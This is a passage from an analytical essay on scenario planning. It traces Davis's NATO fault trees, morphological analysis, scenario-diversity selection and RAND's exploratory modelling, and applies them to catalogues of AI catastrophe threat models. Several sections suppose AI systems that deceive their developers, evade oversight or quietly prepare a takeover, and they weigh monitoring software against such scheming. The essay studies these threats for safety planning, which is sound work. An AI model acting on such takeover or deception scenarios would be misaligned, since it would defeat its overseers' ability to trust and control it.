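The table in Davis's study has more than 20 entries. Even two settings for each of 20 variables would produce over a million scenarios. Nobody could study them all, and Davis conceded that choosing among them was an art that could produce "great insights" or "great mischief". An analyst could seem to prove almost anything by picking convenient assumptions. Computers have since made it easier to search so many scenarios systematically.

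To organise the results, Davis drew a fault tree of the ways NATO could lose. In one branch, the Pact finds holes in the front line, because the allies mobilise unevenly or have stationed their troops in the wrong places. In another, it wears down a line that has too few reserves behind it. Others include a commander's blunder, attacks on rear areas, and a failure to get available ammunition to the units that need it, perhaps because the allies never planned how to share it. Several branches have little to do with how well NATO's forces would do in a simple war of attrition, which is what most analysts studied.

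The tree gives planners a reason to work on several branches at once. Suppose that a defence can fail in four independent ways, each with a probability of 20%. It then holds with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

If planners make one of these failures impossible, the figure rises to 51%. If they halve the probability of each of the four, it rises to 66%. The second policy may cost more, but a planner who has studied only one branch won't think to compare them.

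Davis wanted a second tree drawn from the Soviet side, because an attacker has different worries and can choose the time and place of the war. This led him to the threat he found most plausible. Much of the Soviet army was at low readiness and would need at least two months of training to be reliable, so an immediate surprise attack would leave the Soviet Union without dependable reserves. A full, open mobilisation would give NATO time to prepare. To avoid both problems, a clever Soviet planner would improve his weaker units gradually after a breakdown in relations, perhaps over many months. He would then mobilise quickly and attack before NATO was in place, while hinting that war could still be avoided if NATO did nothing provocative, such as mobilising.

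"Every analyst has his own favorite threat scenario, but this is mine," Davis wrote. He had no probabilities to support the choice, and he did not claim that the attack would succeed against a watchful NATO. But the scenario suggested a remedy that would not show up in a simple count of divisions, an arms-control agreement limiting how far the Soviet Union could raise the readiness of its reserves. To break it, Soviet leaders would have to call up tens of thousands of civilians, which inspectors would probably notice.

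### Why a standard scenario survives

Many people inside the system knew that the standard case was too narrow. In the army journal *Parameters*, an officer named Lunsford complained that planners were building forces for "specific, rigid scenarios" and neglecting the other things that armed forces do. Yet he also credited the method with bringing objectivity to decisions that each service (the army, navy and air force) had once made in its own interest. A secretary of defence can't compare budget requests from the army and the air force if each is based on a different war, but if both are based on the same war, the secretary can at least ask which would do more to win it.

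A standard war also helps to settle arguments over money. Troxell writes that planners must decide how large a force the country needs and then persuade Congress. A named enemy makes the second task much easier, because the question becomes whether the United States can beat that enemy. He thinks this was the main reason high defence spending kept its political support for decades. General Colin Powell felt the loss of such an enemy in 1991, when he said "I'm running out of demons" as the Soviet threat faded.

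Officials then adopted a new standard, two regional wars at once, and the services learned to use that as well. The research group CSBA found that later defence reviews had added new missions to the regional-war scenarios instead of replacing them, which let the services keep justifying existing programmes.

Existing models also favour a standard scenario. Analysts could do the older kind of European study with a table of divisions and a spreadsheet, and Davis agreed that it had produced sensible advice, such as storing equipment in Germany for troops who would arrive by air. But its scores mainly measured firepower, and enthusiasts used them to "prove" that infantry divisions were a waste of money, although infantry can be very effective in some terrain. Analysts also tended to leave how to use the forces to the generals, so they said little about command, logistics or strategy, the things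 NATO was most likely to be able to improve in a decade when it could not expect more divisions.

Mazarr and colleagues found that a detailed scenario takes so much time to produce, and needs approval from so many offices, that people become reluctant to question it. A case that began as one example of what might happen then comes to define what forces are for. This can happen even if no one thinks the scenario is likely or especially vivid.

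### Which of these causes also apply to AI

The two cases are most alike in how ease of modelling shapes which dangers get attention. Capability tests suit the dangers on the AI companies' lists, just as counting divisions suited the war in Germany. A company that relies on such tests will probably neglect gradual loss of control, even if nobody there finds takeover stories exciting.

Advocacy is harder to establish for AI. AI researchers and companies probably do sometimes favour threats that make their own work look necessary. But the evidence about the American military services comes from decades of budgets and official reviews, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Advocates in AI also disagree about whether extinction should get more attention or less.

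The field has common reference points, such as the three areas of concern that the leading developers share. These make it easier to compare companies' precautions, as the standard war did for the services. But they are topics, not scenarios, and don't specify who acts, how much warning there is or what governments do. Davis could show that the standard war was fragile because its assumptions were explicit enough to change one by one. *AI 2027* is detailed enough for the same treatment, but it is one group's story, not an agreed planning case. In this respect, the study of AI catastrophe may suffer from having no standard scenario.

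### Where the comparison breaks down

A secretary of defence could approve a scenario and make every service plan for it, but no one has that authority over AI threat models. Companies, governments and academics choose their own, which may be why the sixteen models sorted earlier form two clusters instead of one. With no one in charge, no one is responsible for filling the gaps either. Separate choices also do not guarantee variety, since the leading companies arrived at nearly the same short list.

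Davis could also use real wars to set limits on his uncertain numbers, though the limits were wide enough to change the winner. No AI catastrophe has happened, and expert opinion is a poor substitute, as the strong disagreement in the 2020 survey of AI researchers shows. Analysts found it hard to predict a war between two well-studied armies, and an AI catastrophe is much harder to predict, so a single AI scenario deserves even less trust as a baseline than the war in Germany did.

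Military planners also learned from real wars, though slowly and with heavy losses. AI researchers have only small incidents to learn from, and if Korea and Vietnam did not make planners abandon the standard war, a few misbehaving AI agents are unlikely to change what companies prepare for. AI researchers also have less time. The Soviet army changed little enough between 1970 and 1980 that an old scenario was still of some use. AI systems can change beyond recognition in the 18 to 24 months that, according to Mazarr and colleagues, the Pentagon commonly takes to approve a scenario and begin analysing it in detail.

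The most important difference may be that Soviet planners could study NATO's defences and look for a weak point, as Davis's favourite threat assumes. A terrorist or a scheming AI could do the same, but in six of the sixteen AI threat models nobody intends the harm. Competing companies can still get around a safeguard, for example by moving to countries with weaker rules, but they do so to save money and would stop if moving no longer saved them any. A fault tree is useful for these threats, but there is no use in adding a second tree from the enemy's side.

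### What planners for AI can take from the record

The Cold War record is not enough to determine how much attention AI takeover deserves. American planners underrated the wars they fought in Asia, but that doesn't make it more likely that AI researchers overrate takeover. Davis's way of questioning a plan is more useful, and it can be applied without a human enemy or agreed probabilities.

An AI company might plausibly expect that a model may try to deceive its developers, and so plan to test every model before release and hold back any that fail. Like the war in Germany, this case mixes pessimism with optimism. The AI is hostile and cunning, but the tests detect its deception, the managers act on the results, and no competitor releases a similar model first. Each of these hopeful assumptions could be wrong. In *AI 2027*, for instance, the developers see evidence of deception and carry on,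 partly because they fear losing a race. If that is plausible, better tests will achieve little unless something makes managers act on the results, such as a law or an outside inspector with the power to stop a release.

The value of a safeguard should also change with the scenario, as the value of Davis's anti-reinforcement weapon did. Software that watches AI agents for signs of disobedience could help a great deal against a scheming AI, but very little against a coup or a gradual loss of control, in which the AI systems do as they are told. A company that rated the software only against a scheming AI could easily spend too much on it, and would have no reason to look for safeguards that work in the other two scenarios.

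Davis's preferred threat also suggests a way to find scenarios that people have missed. He kept the enemy, the place and the quick attack from the standard war, and changed what happened in the months before. Writers on AI have tended to reverse every feature of the sudden takeover at once, but they could instead change some features and keep the rest. They might then imagine an AI system that prepares for a sudden takeover slowly and in plain sight, by making itself useful.

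## Building a varied scenario set

Davis changed some features of the standard war and kept the rest, but he relied on intuition to decide which ones to change. Morphological analysis does this more systematically. An analyst lists every possible combination of features and discards those that contradict themselves. Because nobody can plan against hundreds of scenarios, the analyst then uses a second procedure to pick a few of the remaining ones that differ from one another as much as possible.

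### Combining the features

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky proposed morphological analysis and used it for problems from astronomy to technological forecasting. The researcher Tom Ritchey later developed it into a four-step, computer-aided method for policy problems.

1. Choose the dimensions on which outcomes can differ.
2. List the values of each dimension, so that they cover every possibility and do not overlap.
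3. Take every pair of values from different dimensions and judge whether both could be true at once.
4. Strike out every combination that contains an impossible pair, and keep the rest.

The third step makes large problems manageable. If the dimensions have v₁, v₂, … values, the number of combinations is the product of all of them, but the number of pairs is only

the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two dimensions i and j

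Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives the example of nine dimensions with four values each. These produce 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs of values from different dimensions.

The grid used earlier to sort the AI threat models has four dimensions: speed (two values), number of actors (two), source of intent (three) and visible warning (two). It has 24 cells, and the number of pairs is

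(2 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (3 × 2) = 30

Judging pairs helps because a pair is easier to think about than a whole story, and because each verdict has its own reason that someone else can dispute. It doesn't reduce the number of judgments here, since a grid this small has more pairs than combinations.

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair. Some pairs are logically contradictory. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, for example, building only in the largest cities was incompatible with giving everyone in the country the same quality of shelter. Others conflict with what people know about the world, such as a strategy of preventing earthquakes. Others would be bad policy. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, rejected giving specialised equipment to crews without the training to use it.

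That last reason shouldn't be used to exclude scenarios from a study of catastrophes. It would be reckless for a government to let AI decide when to escalate a war, but a government could still do it. Ritchey accepts normative reasons only if analysts label them clearly. In *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), he adds that analysts should stay open to combinations that at first seem "just plain weird".

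### Judging the thirty pairs

Of the thirty pairs, 27 are already settled because they occur in at least one of the sixteen published threat models. For each of these, someone has written a story, or at least an argument, in which both values hold. The other three are a gradual catastrophe with one decisive actor, a gradual catastrophe that people intend, and a catastrophe that one actor causes without anyone intending it.

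All three pairs seem possible. The slowly tightening surveillance state mentioned earlier would be an example of the first two. An example of the third would be most hospitals, banks and power companies running on copies of one AI model with a hidden fault. An analyst who ruled out all three pairs would remove ten cells and leave 14.

So all 24 cells remain, which isn't unusual for this kind of subject. Ritchey finds that between 1% and 10% of combinations remain in most grids, but the share is often much higher in models of the distant future, because it is hard to be confident that something can't happen.

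The exercise still shows gaps in the literature. Fourteen cells of the grid are empty, and ten of these contain at least one of the three missing pairs of features. Two new stories, one about the surveillance state and one about the faulty model, would cover all three pairs.

Checking pairs of values can't detect a problem that arises only when three values combine. For example, many actors can mean harm, many actors can cause a catastrophe without warning, and people who mean harm can keep it secret. But if many actors deliberately caused a catastrophe without warning, several independent plots would have to stay hidden, which is much harder to believe.

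### What a wrong exclusion would hide

An analyst might rule out sudden catastrophes with a visible warning, assuming that nobody sees a sudden event coming. That single assumption would remove six of the 24 cells, one for each combination of actors and intent.

It would also delete four of the sixteen published models: *AI 2027*, Christiano's influence-seeking systems, the automated drone war and the social singularity. In all four, the warnings come before the fast part begins. The grid defines a sudden catastrophe as one in which people lose, within about two years, the ability to recover. That can follow a decade of scandals, so it is a mistake to read "sudden" as "unexpected".

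The error would affect how companies prepare. In *AI 2027*, the developers see evidence of deception and have to decide whether to continue. A company could prepare for that decision by agreeing in advance what evidence would make it stop. A planner who had excluded the pair would assume that developers get no such choice in a fast catastrophe, and would probably not prepare for it.

*Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes a scenario set that Johansen and a small group of experts built for Norway's chief of defence. They described threats to Norway by actor (such as a state or a network), goal, method and means. These dimensions had 4, 4, 8 and 6 possible values, which gave 768 combinations and 176 pairs of values. Judging one pair inconsistent rules out every combination that contains it, and the group's judgements left only 12 combinations. The group sorted these into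 six classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, crime and peacetime military operations.

One of the rejected pairs was a state taking military control of all of Norway. The group thought that only Russia might want to do this, and that Russia couldn't assemble the necessary forces before Norway and NATO had organised a defence. Overthrowing the Norwegian government would require control of the whole country, so the group also dropped every scenario with regime change as its goal, which left a defence planner's worst cases out of the set.

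The group may well have been right about Norway, but its verdict was a forecast about Russia's army and NATO's unity, and in the grid it had the same effect as a logical contradiction. In February 2022 Russia sent troops towards Kyiv to overthrow the Ukrainian government. This shows that a neighbour of Russia should be cautious about ruling out regime change, though it doesn't refute the verdict on Norway, because Ukraine wasn't in NATO.

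Johansen recommends testing how the results change under different verdicts, which is easy because anyone can find a rejected pair and restore it. Ritchey also uses a middle verdict for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched. For AI, where there is so little experience to rely on, it would be sensible to reject only logical contradictions and give every merely unlikely pair the middle verdict.

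### Choosing a few that lie far apart

Twenty-four scenarios are still too many to study in depth. Johansen cites a common rule that decision-makers can work with four at most. The Norwegian planners worked around this limit by using six broad classes to define the military's tasks, and specific cases within each class to work out what forces those tasks required.

In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) propose a method for choosing scenarios called Scenario Diversity Analysis. It starts from a list of variables and their possible states, then uses a measure of difference to find the set of scenarios that are as different from one another as possible. They designed it to correct conservatism, where every scenario stays close to business as usual, and imbalance, where a set arbitrarily mixes conservative and extreme scenarios.

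A set of scenarios is conservative when it stays close to a familiar case, and for writers on AI catastrophe that case is a disaster rather than a mild continuation of the present. Four versions of a sudden takeover would therefore be a conservative set, even if all four ended in human extinction.

You can choose a varied set from the AI grid by hand. The distance between two scenarios is the number of dimensions on which they differ, from zero to four. A set of four scenarios has six pairs, and the aim is to make the smallest distance between any pair as large as possible.

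The best achievable result is two. Intent has only three values, so at least two of the four scenarios must share one. Those two could differ on three dimensions only if they were opposites in speed, actors and warning. Any other scenario would then match one of them on at least two of those three dimensions, so it would differ from that one on at most two dimensions, counting intent.

This set achieves it:

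| Scenario | Speed | Actors | Intent | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | Sudden | One | AI | No |
| Automated drone war | Sudden | Many | People | Yes |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Nobody | No |
| Surveillance state | Gradual | One | People | Yes |

The drone war and the surveillance state differ on two dimensions, because people intend the harm in both. Every other pair differs on three.

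Nobody has yet written a full threat model of the surveillance state, but one might go like this. A government buys AI systems to read messages and camera footage, at first to catch terrorists. The systems make it cheap to watch everyone, so the police begin to identify protest organisers before they act. Newspapers and human rights groups report each step, but no single step seems serious enough to bring down the government. Over fifteen years, AI replaces most of the officials who might have refused an order. By the time a majority wants the government gone, nobody can organise to remove it.

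The next table compares this set with two others. The second set is heavy on takeovers and contains Alex, *AI 2027*, the flash economy and the engineered pandemic. The third takes Alex and the sharp left turn from one of the two main clusters in the literature, and the hot mess and gradual disempowerment from the other. The last column counts the cells of the grid that match a scenario in the set or differ from it on only one dimension.

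| Set | Smallest distance | Average distance | Cells within one change (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 2 | 2.8 | 22 |
| Takeover-heavy | 1 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Two clusters | 0 | 2.7 | 12 |

The takeover-heavy set is less varied than it looks. Its four scenarios involve a deceptive model in a laboratory, a race between AI developers, several superintelligences dividing up the Earth, and a terrorist with a virus. All four catastrophes are sudden, and only 4 of the 12 gradual cells are within one change of any of them.

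The third set shows why the smallest distance is a better measure than the average. Its average is almost as high as the varied set's, because Alex and the hot mess differ on every dimension. But it contains only two kinds of scenario, each twice, and it comes close to fewer cells than the takeover-heavy set. Measuring the AI literature by average distance could therefore make it look more diverse than it is.

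Of the 10,626 ways to choose four cells from the grid, 216 tie for the best by distance, with both the highest possible minimum and the highest possible average. Only one of these sets is made up entirely of cells that already contain a published model. It combines *AI 2027*, the production web, Carlsmith's power-seeking AI, and either the coup or the engineered pandemic. It depends on coding Carlsmith's model as gradual, which is doubtful, so a planner who wants a varied set will probably have to write at least one new scenario.

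### How climate scenarios score

Climate research has used scenario sets for much longer than AI research has. The emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are based on storylines about how the world's economy and population might develop. Carlsen and colleagues tested their method on these storylines and found that they could have been more diverse. Governments and scientists around the world relied on these scenarios, so even well-resourced experts evidently don't produce a maximally varied set unless they deliberately try to.

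Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) later reached a more favourable result in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*. They assessed six major global sets and found that they did relatively well. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a set can fall short of the maximum and still be good. They also found that adding scenarios covers more of the space but makes some of them redundant.

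The AI grid has the same trade-off. Two scenarios can differ on all four dimensions, and three can differ from one another on at least three. With four to eight scenarios, the closest pair can differ on at most two dimensions, and with nine, at least one pair differs on only one. So on this measure, a planner who has accepted four scenarios could go up to eight without the closest pair becoming more alike, if there is time to study them all.

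A scenario set can score highly because it is well spread over the dimensions its makers chose, and still miss whatever they didn't think to include. *Advancing a toolkit of diverse futures approaches for global environmental assessments* (Pereira, Kuiper and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the scenarios used in such assessments and listed surprise, imagination, scale and diversity among their main weaknesses.

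### Scenario sets for AI

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), of the US National Intelligence University, applied morphological analysis to AI on a much larger scale. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* uses 14 dimensions, including how fast AI advances, how widely it spreads, how countries compete and how strong international governance is. Each dimension has three or four values, which gives 15,116,544 combinations.

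The team asked experts to rate the impact and likelihood of each value separately, instead of showing them finished stories. An appeal for participants, *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, said the aim was to assess a broad range of conditions, including speculative ones, not to forecast. This is a good design because a persuasive plot can't sway experts who rate one value at a time. The team received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge.

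The experts gave a fast takeoff, a very rapid jump in AI ability, the highest impact score of any value, 88 out of 100. They rated its likelihood at 45, compared with 55 for each of two more moderate kinds of transition. They also thought powerful AI was less likely to be concentrated in a few hands (38) than spread among several centres of power (66). They were more worried about AI that seeks influence, which scored 84 for impact and 65 for likelihood. As in the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, respondents took sudden takeover seriously but did not consider it clearly the most likely scenario.

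The team's next step, averaging two of these ratings to score a pair of values, is less convincing. For example, artificial general intelligence had a likelihood of 51 and a competitive takeoff had 55, so the pair scored 53. If the ratings were probabilities and the two were independent, the pair would score 28. Averaging therefore builds in the conjunction fallacy, and the error grows with every added feature, because the average stays near 50 while the true probability keeps falling.

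The consistency check also seems to have removed very little. It left 1,120 pairs, but values from different dimensions can form only about 1,000, so the total must include duplicates or pairs of values from the same dimension. The team then grouped pairs with similar scores with a clustering algorithm and developed the groups into four futures.

| Future | How AI advances | Who has it | When advanced AI arrives |
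|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, as countries turn inward | Many people and groups | After 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Quickly, through open competition | Technology monopolies and blocs of countries | 2042–2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpectedly, as many simple systems link up | Networks of AI systems | 2042–2062 |
| Emergence | Very fast, during an arms race | A non-Western state or its companies | Before 2042 |

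Grouping features by score puts together those that experts rated alike, rather than choosing scenarios that differ widely. Emergence, for instance, combines a fast takeoff, concentrated control, an early date and an AI that seeks power. The method split scenarios into features, then recombined them into something close to the familiar takeover story.

Three of the four futures place advanced AI after 2042. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A planner who accepts that forecast can use only the fourth future, Emergence. The set has no future in which AI arrives early but spreads widely or advances at a steadier pace. The original grid contained millions of combinations with an early date, so this gap comes from how the team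 selected from it.

Kilian and colleagues also found two groups of features that tended to receive similar ratings. One group leaned towards slower change and widely distributed AI, and the other towards fast change and concentrated control. These groups resemble the two clusters in the sixteen published models. The ratings suggest that experts as well as writers tend to think of the features in two groups, but they can't show whether the features would go together in reality.

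Structured methods don't guarantee variety if they start from a narrow question. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees to map how an AI might improve itself and seize control. The analysis is careful, and its authors say it can guide efforts to reduce the risk, but every path ends with the same kind of event. Its structure also comes from the published literature, so it can't reveal much that the literature has missed.

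In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) argue that researchers should combine scenarios of how AI develops with scenarios of the world it develops in. Their example is atomic technology, whose effects depended heavily on when and where it emerged. The first atomic bombs came at the end of a world war and just before a long rivalry between two great powers.

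Their argument shows that the 24-cell grid lacks a dimension for the state of the world. The same deceptive model might do far less harm if it appeared when the leading governments trusted one another enough to shut their systems down together. Adding a dimension with two values, cooperation and rivalry, would double the grid to 48 cells but require only 18 more judgments, one for each pairing of a new value with one of the nine existing values.

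### Objections to the method

The most serious objection is that the people choosing the dimensions are the same people whose imagination is in doubt. A missing dimension is harder to notice than a missing scenario, because the finished grid looks complete. Johansen concedes that no one can be certain the grid covers every scenario.

People who can't think of a new scenario unaided may still recognise one when they see its features side by side in a grid. For example, gradual catastrophes and single decisive actors are each common in the literature, and only the combination is missing. Recombination can therefore reveal missing combinations of known ideas, but it can't supply an idea that nobody involved has had.

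The group needs people from outside it. Pereira and colleagues recommend combining global scenarios with ones that local groups develop from the bottom up. Ritchey insists on an outside facilitator with no stake in the problem, and says that senior managers should stay out of the sessions because they tend to dominate them. An AI company could follow this advice by inviting historians, police officers and trade unionists to propose dimensions before its own safety staff do. Some researchers now use a language model to simulate the whole panel of experts, which is much cheaper, but a model trained on the existing literature may well have that literature's blind spots.

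Critics can also object that selecting for diversity ignores probability. The method gives a bizarre combination the same chance of selection as a likely one, and may even favour the bizarre one. For example, if speed had five values, from days to decades, and distance were the number of steps between them, a set chosen for maximum distance would tend to include the two ends and skip the middle, where the most likely scenario may be.

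Johansen replies that a scenario belongs in a planning set if it might happen, whether or not it is likely. That is reasonable when the set is used to test plans, because a plan that fails in an unlikely but possible case has a weakness worth knowing about. But it doesn't justify splitting a budget equally among four scenarios. Even a diverse set is hard to use for setting priorities, because there are few methods for assigning probabilities to AI risk scenarios or comparing their importance, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

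Probability can still play a part. Since 216 sets tie for the best score on the AI grid, a planner can choose the most probable of them without losing diversity. Newer methods include plausibility from the start. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2021) looks for scenarios that are both plausible and different from one another, and *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses optimisation to find sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. But these methods depend on judgments of plausibility, which vivid detail can also distort.

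Finally, the results depend on how the analyst divides the values. Suppose that the analyst splits "people" into three values (states, institutions and individuals), and that a company rather than a government runs the slow surveillance scheme. The drone war and the surveillance scheme then differ on intent as well as speed and actors. The smallest distance in the varied set rises from two to three, although the stories have hardly changed.

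Under Ritchey's test, the analyst should merge two neighbouring values if they receive the same verdict in every pair, because the distinction between them makes no difference, and should split any value that is too broad to judge. The test works well in a grid with many exclusions but doesn't help in the AI grid, where all thirty pairs are possible and the rule would therefore merge everything.

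*Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) addresses the problem at the point where scenarios are selected. Lord and colleagues designed their method to give reliable results even when people are unsure how to frame the factors and states, or disagree about which combinations count as diverse. CGIAR, an international partnership for agricultural research, has used the method with its partners to develop scenarios about food security and environmental change.

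An analyst without such software can at least repeat the comparison under several divisions. On the AI grid, the scores change but the ranking doesn't. If "people" is split into three values, the smallest distance in the takeover-heavy set is still one, because Alex and *AI 2027* still differ only in whether there is a warning. So a ranking of sets by variety can be much more reliable than any particular score.

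Deciding which distinctions belong in the grid is harder. One sensible answer is to keep those that change which safeguards work. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) take this approach in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, selecting scenarios both for their variety and for the weaknesses they expose in a proposed policy.

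## Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

A planner can also start with a plan instead of a set of scenarios. An analyst tests a proposed safeguard under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and looks for what the failures have in common. The analyst chooses the scenarios last, including each one because it exposes a weakness in the plan.

### From war games to exploratory models

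The approach grew out of the RAND research that Davis later applied to the war in Europe. Analysts had usually picked a scenario and then calculated what would happen in it. In the automated war games that Davis and Winnefeld described in 1983, analysts instead wrote rules for how the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries would behave, and the computer produced the scenario. Anyone who wanted the game to produce the Pentagon's official scenario had to find assumptions that led to it, so some people called the system an "assumptions trap". The simulated governments could blunder, because each predicted the other's moves with a model that might be wrong. Davis and Winnefeld admitted that the results could be no better than the rules.

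Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, explained what models are good for when their predictions can't be checked. Engineers can trust a digital wind tunnel because they can test its predictions by experiment, but nobody can stage a third world war several times to find out which combat model is right. Bankes invents a cautionary tale in which the military commissions a model of everything that might affect a battle. The model grows to several million lines of code, with too many inputs for anyone to test properly. Eventually it becomes too unwieldy to use, and work begins on its successor. He argues that extra detail makes an uncheckable model look realistic without making it more reliable.

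His alternative, exploratory modelling, treats each run of a model as an experiment that shows what would follow if certain assumptions were true. An analyst learns very little about the world from a single run, but a conclusion that holds under every plausible set of assumptions is useful even if nobody knows which set is true. An analyst can also set every uncertain number in a policy's favour, and if the policy still fails, there is no need to settle those numbers. A journal article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), brought Bankes's ideas to a wider audience. *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis*, by Brooks, Bankes and Bennett, gave the US Air Force a practical case study. It compared mixes of weapons when no one knew how reliable the weapons would be, how often aircraft could fly or how quickly forces would arrive.

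Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, turned exploratory modelling into a way of choosing policies, now usually called robust decision making. Its users generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, then look for a strategy that does reasonably well in most of them compared with the alternatives, rather than the best strategy for one forecast.

One way to compare strategies is by regret, the gap between a strategy's result in a given future and the best result any available strategy could have achieved there. Suppose strategy A scores 100 in one future and 20 in another, while strategy B scores 80 and 70. A's largest regret is 50 and B's is 20, so B is more robust. A has the higher expected score only if the first future has more than a 71% chance. People who disagree about the exact probability can still agree on B if they all put it below 71%.

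Lempert and his co-authors tried the method on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed strategies they tested was robust, so they turned to strategies that change as new information arrives.

### How to find the failures

This search is called scenario discovery. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes a procedure that can be summarized in four steps, starting once the analyst has a plan to test.

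1. State the plan and decide what result would count as failure.
2. Give each uncertain input a plausible range, then run the model many times, varying all the inputs together.
3. Mark every run as a success or a failure.
4. Use an algorithm to find simple combinations of input values that contain most of the failures.

The definition of failure can determine in advance what a computer search finds. If an AI company defines failure as a dangerous model passing its tests, the search may never find gradual loss of control, because the models involved could be honest and obedient. The search will find it if the company defines failure as a catastrophe happening.

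For the fourth step, most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box containing every run and tests cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the runs, from either end of each input's range. It makes the cut that most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats. The method is called "patient" because each cut removes so little. When further cuts stop helping, it tests pasting thin slices back on, in case an earlier cut went too far.

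Analysts judge a box by two measures. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that fail. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and PRIM finds a box with 150 runs, of which 120 fail. Then

coverage = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%

density = 120 ÷ 150 = 80%

The next table shows how the two might change as PRIM cuts the box down.

| Stage | Runs in box | Failures in box | Coverage | Density |
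|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| After some cuts | 400 | 180 | 90% | 45% |
| Chosen box | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| After more cuts | 50 | 48 | 24% | 96% |

The analyst has to choose between a large box, which catches nearly all the failures but also includes many runs in which the plan works, and a small one, in which the plan almost always fails but which leaves out most of the failures. The analyst also wants a box that restricts only a few inputs, because people can't easily remember or discuss a scenario with nine conditions. In this example, 80 failures remain among the 850 runs outside the chosen box, so the analyst would probably run PRIM again on those runs to look for a second box.

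As with Davis's simulated wars, the share of runs that fail is not a probability, because nobody has claimed that all the runs are equally likely. Wider ranges would give a different count.

PRIM can also find patterns that are due only to chance. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists this among PRIM's drawbacks and recommends a statistical test of each limit that a box places on an input. Suppose that dropping one limit would enlarge a box from 150 runs, of which 120 fail, to 160 runs, of which 126 fail. The failure rate would fall only from 80% to 79%. If the true rate were 79%, a box of 150 runs would have at least 120 failures about 40% of the time by chance, so there is no good reason to think that this input matters.

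Boxes are also limited because their sides must run parallel to the input axes. If a plan fails whenever two inputs add up to more than some total, the region of failure has a slanting edge, and a box fits it badly. Ter Horst and colleagues tried an algorithm that can make slanting cuts, but it did no better than the established methods.

### A water plan that failed 120 times

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California, adopted a long-range plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan ignored climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested the plan in 200 cases up to 2030. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed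 in about 120 cases.

Three of the six uncertain inputs explained the failures, but only in combination. Precipitation had to fall by at least 10%, the share that soaked into the region's aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to reduce imported water more than expected. An analyst who changed one input at a time, a common way to test a model, would have found each change fairly harmless.

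The agency then considered a plan with the same first steps, but with a comparison of supply and demand every five years and further action if the gap grew too large. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency settled on a version with some extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25 cases. Local people who doubted climate change could support this plan because they only had to agree to respond if supplies ran short, not to accept a forecast.

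The search can also uncover failures that nobody would think of as a worst case. In his 2012 paper for RAND, Davis describes another water study, in which two sets of conditions accounted for 75% of the failures. In one, the population grew quickly and people saved little, so there wasn't enough water. In the other, the population grew slowly and people saved a lot without being told to, so the agency spent heavily on measures it didn't need. A planner who studied only drought would have missed the second set.

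A RAND analysis of terrorism insurance is closer to the problem of AI because it concerns rare attacks and unpredictable governments. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks, and wanted to know if it would cost taxpayers money. Analysts varied 17 inputs over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay to property owners who had no insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would be expensive. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption reversed that conclusion. Much of the disagreement therefore came from an unexamined guess about how politicians would behave, which better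 forecasts of terrorism would not have corrected.

Defence planners have also tried the method. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) tested stocks of air-launched weapons against many thousands of possible twenty-year series of military campaigns, instead of the one or two standard wars that earlier planners would have used. How well a mix of weapons held up depended partly on the rules for replacing them after each campaign. Planners who study a single war can't discover this, because their analysis ends before the weapons have to be replaced. The study was a demonstration, though, and does not show that the Pentagon would have bought better weapons by using the method.

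### Whether people can use the results

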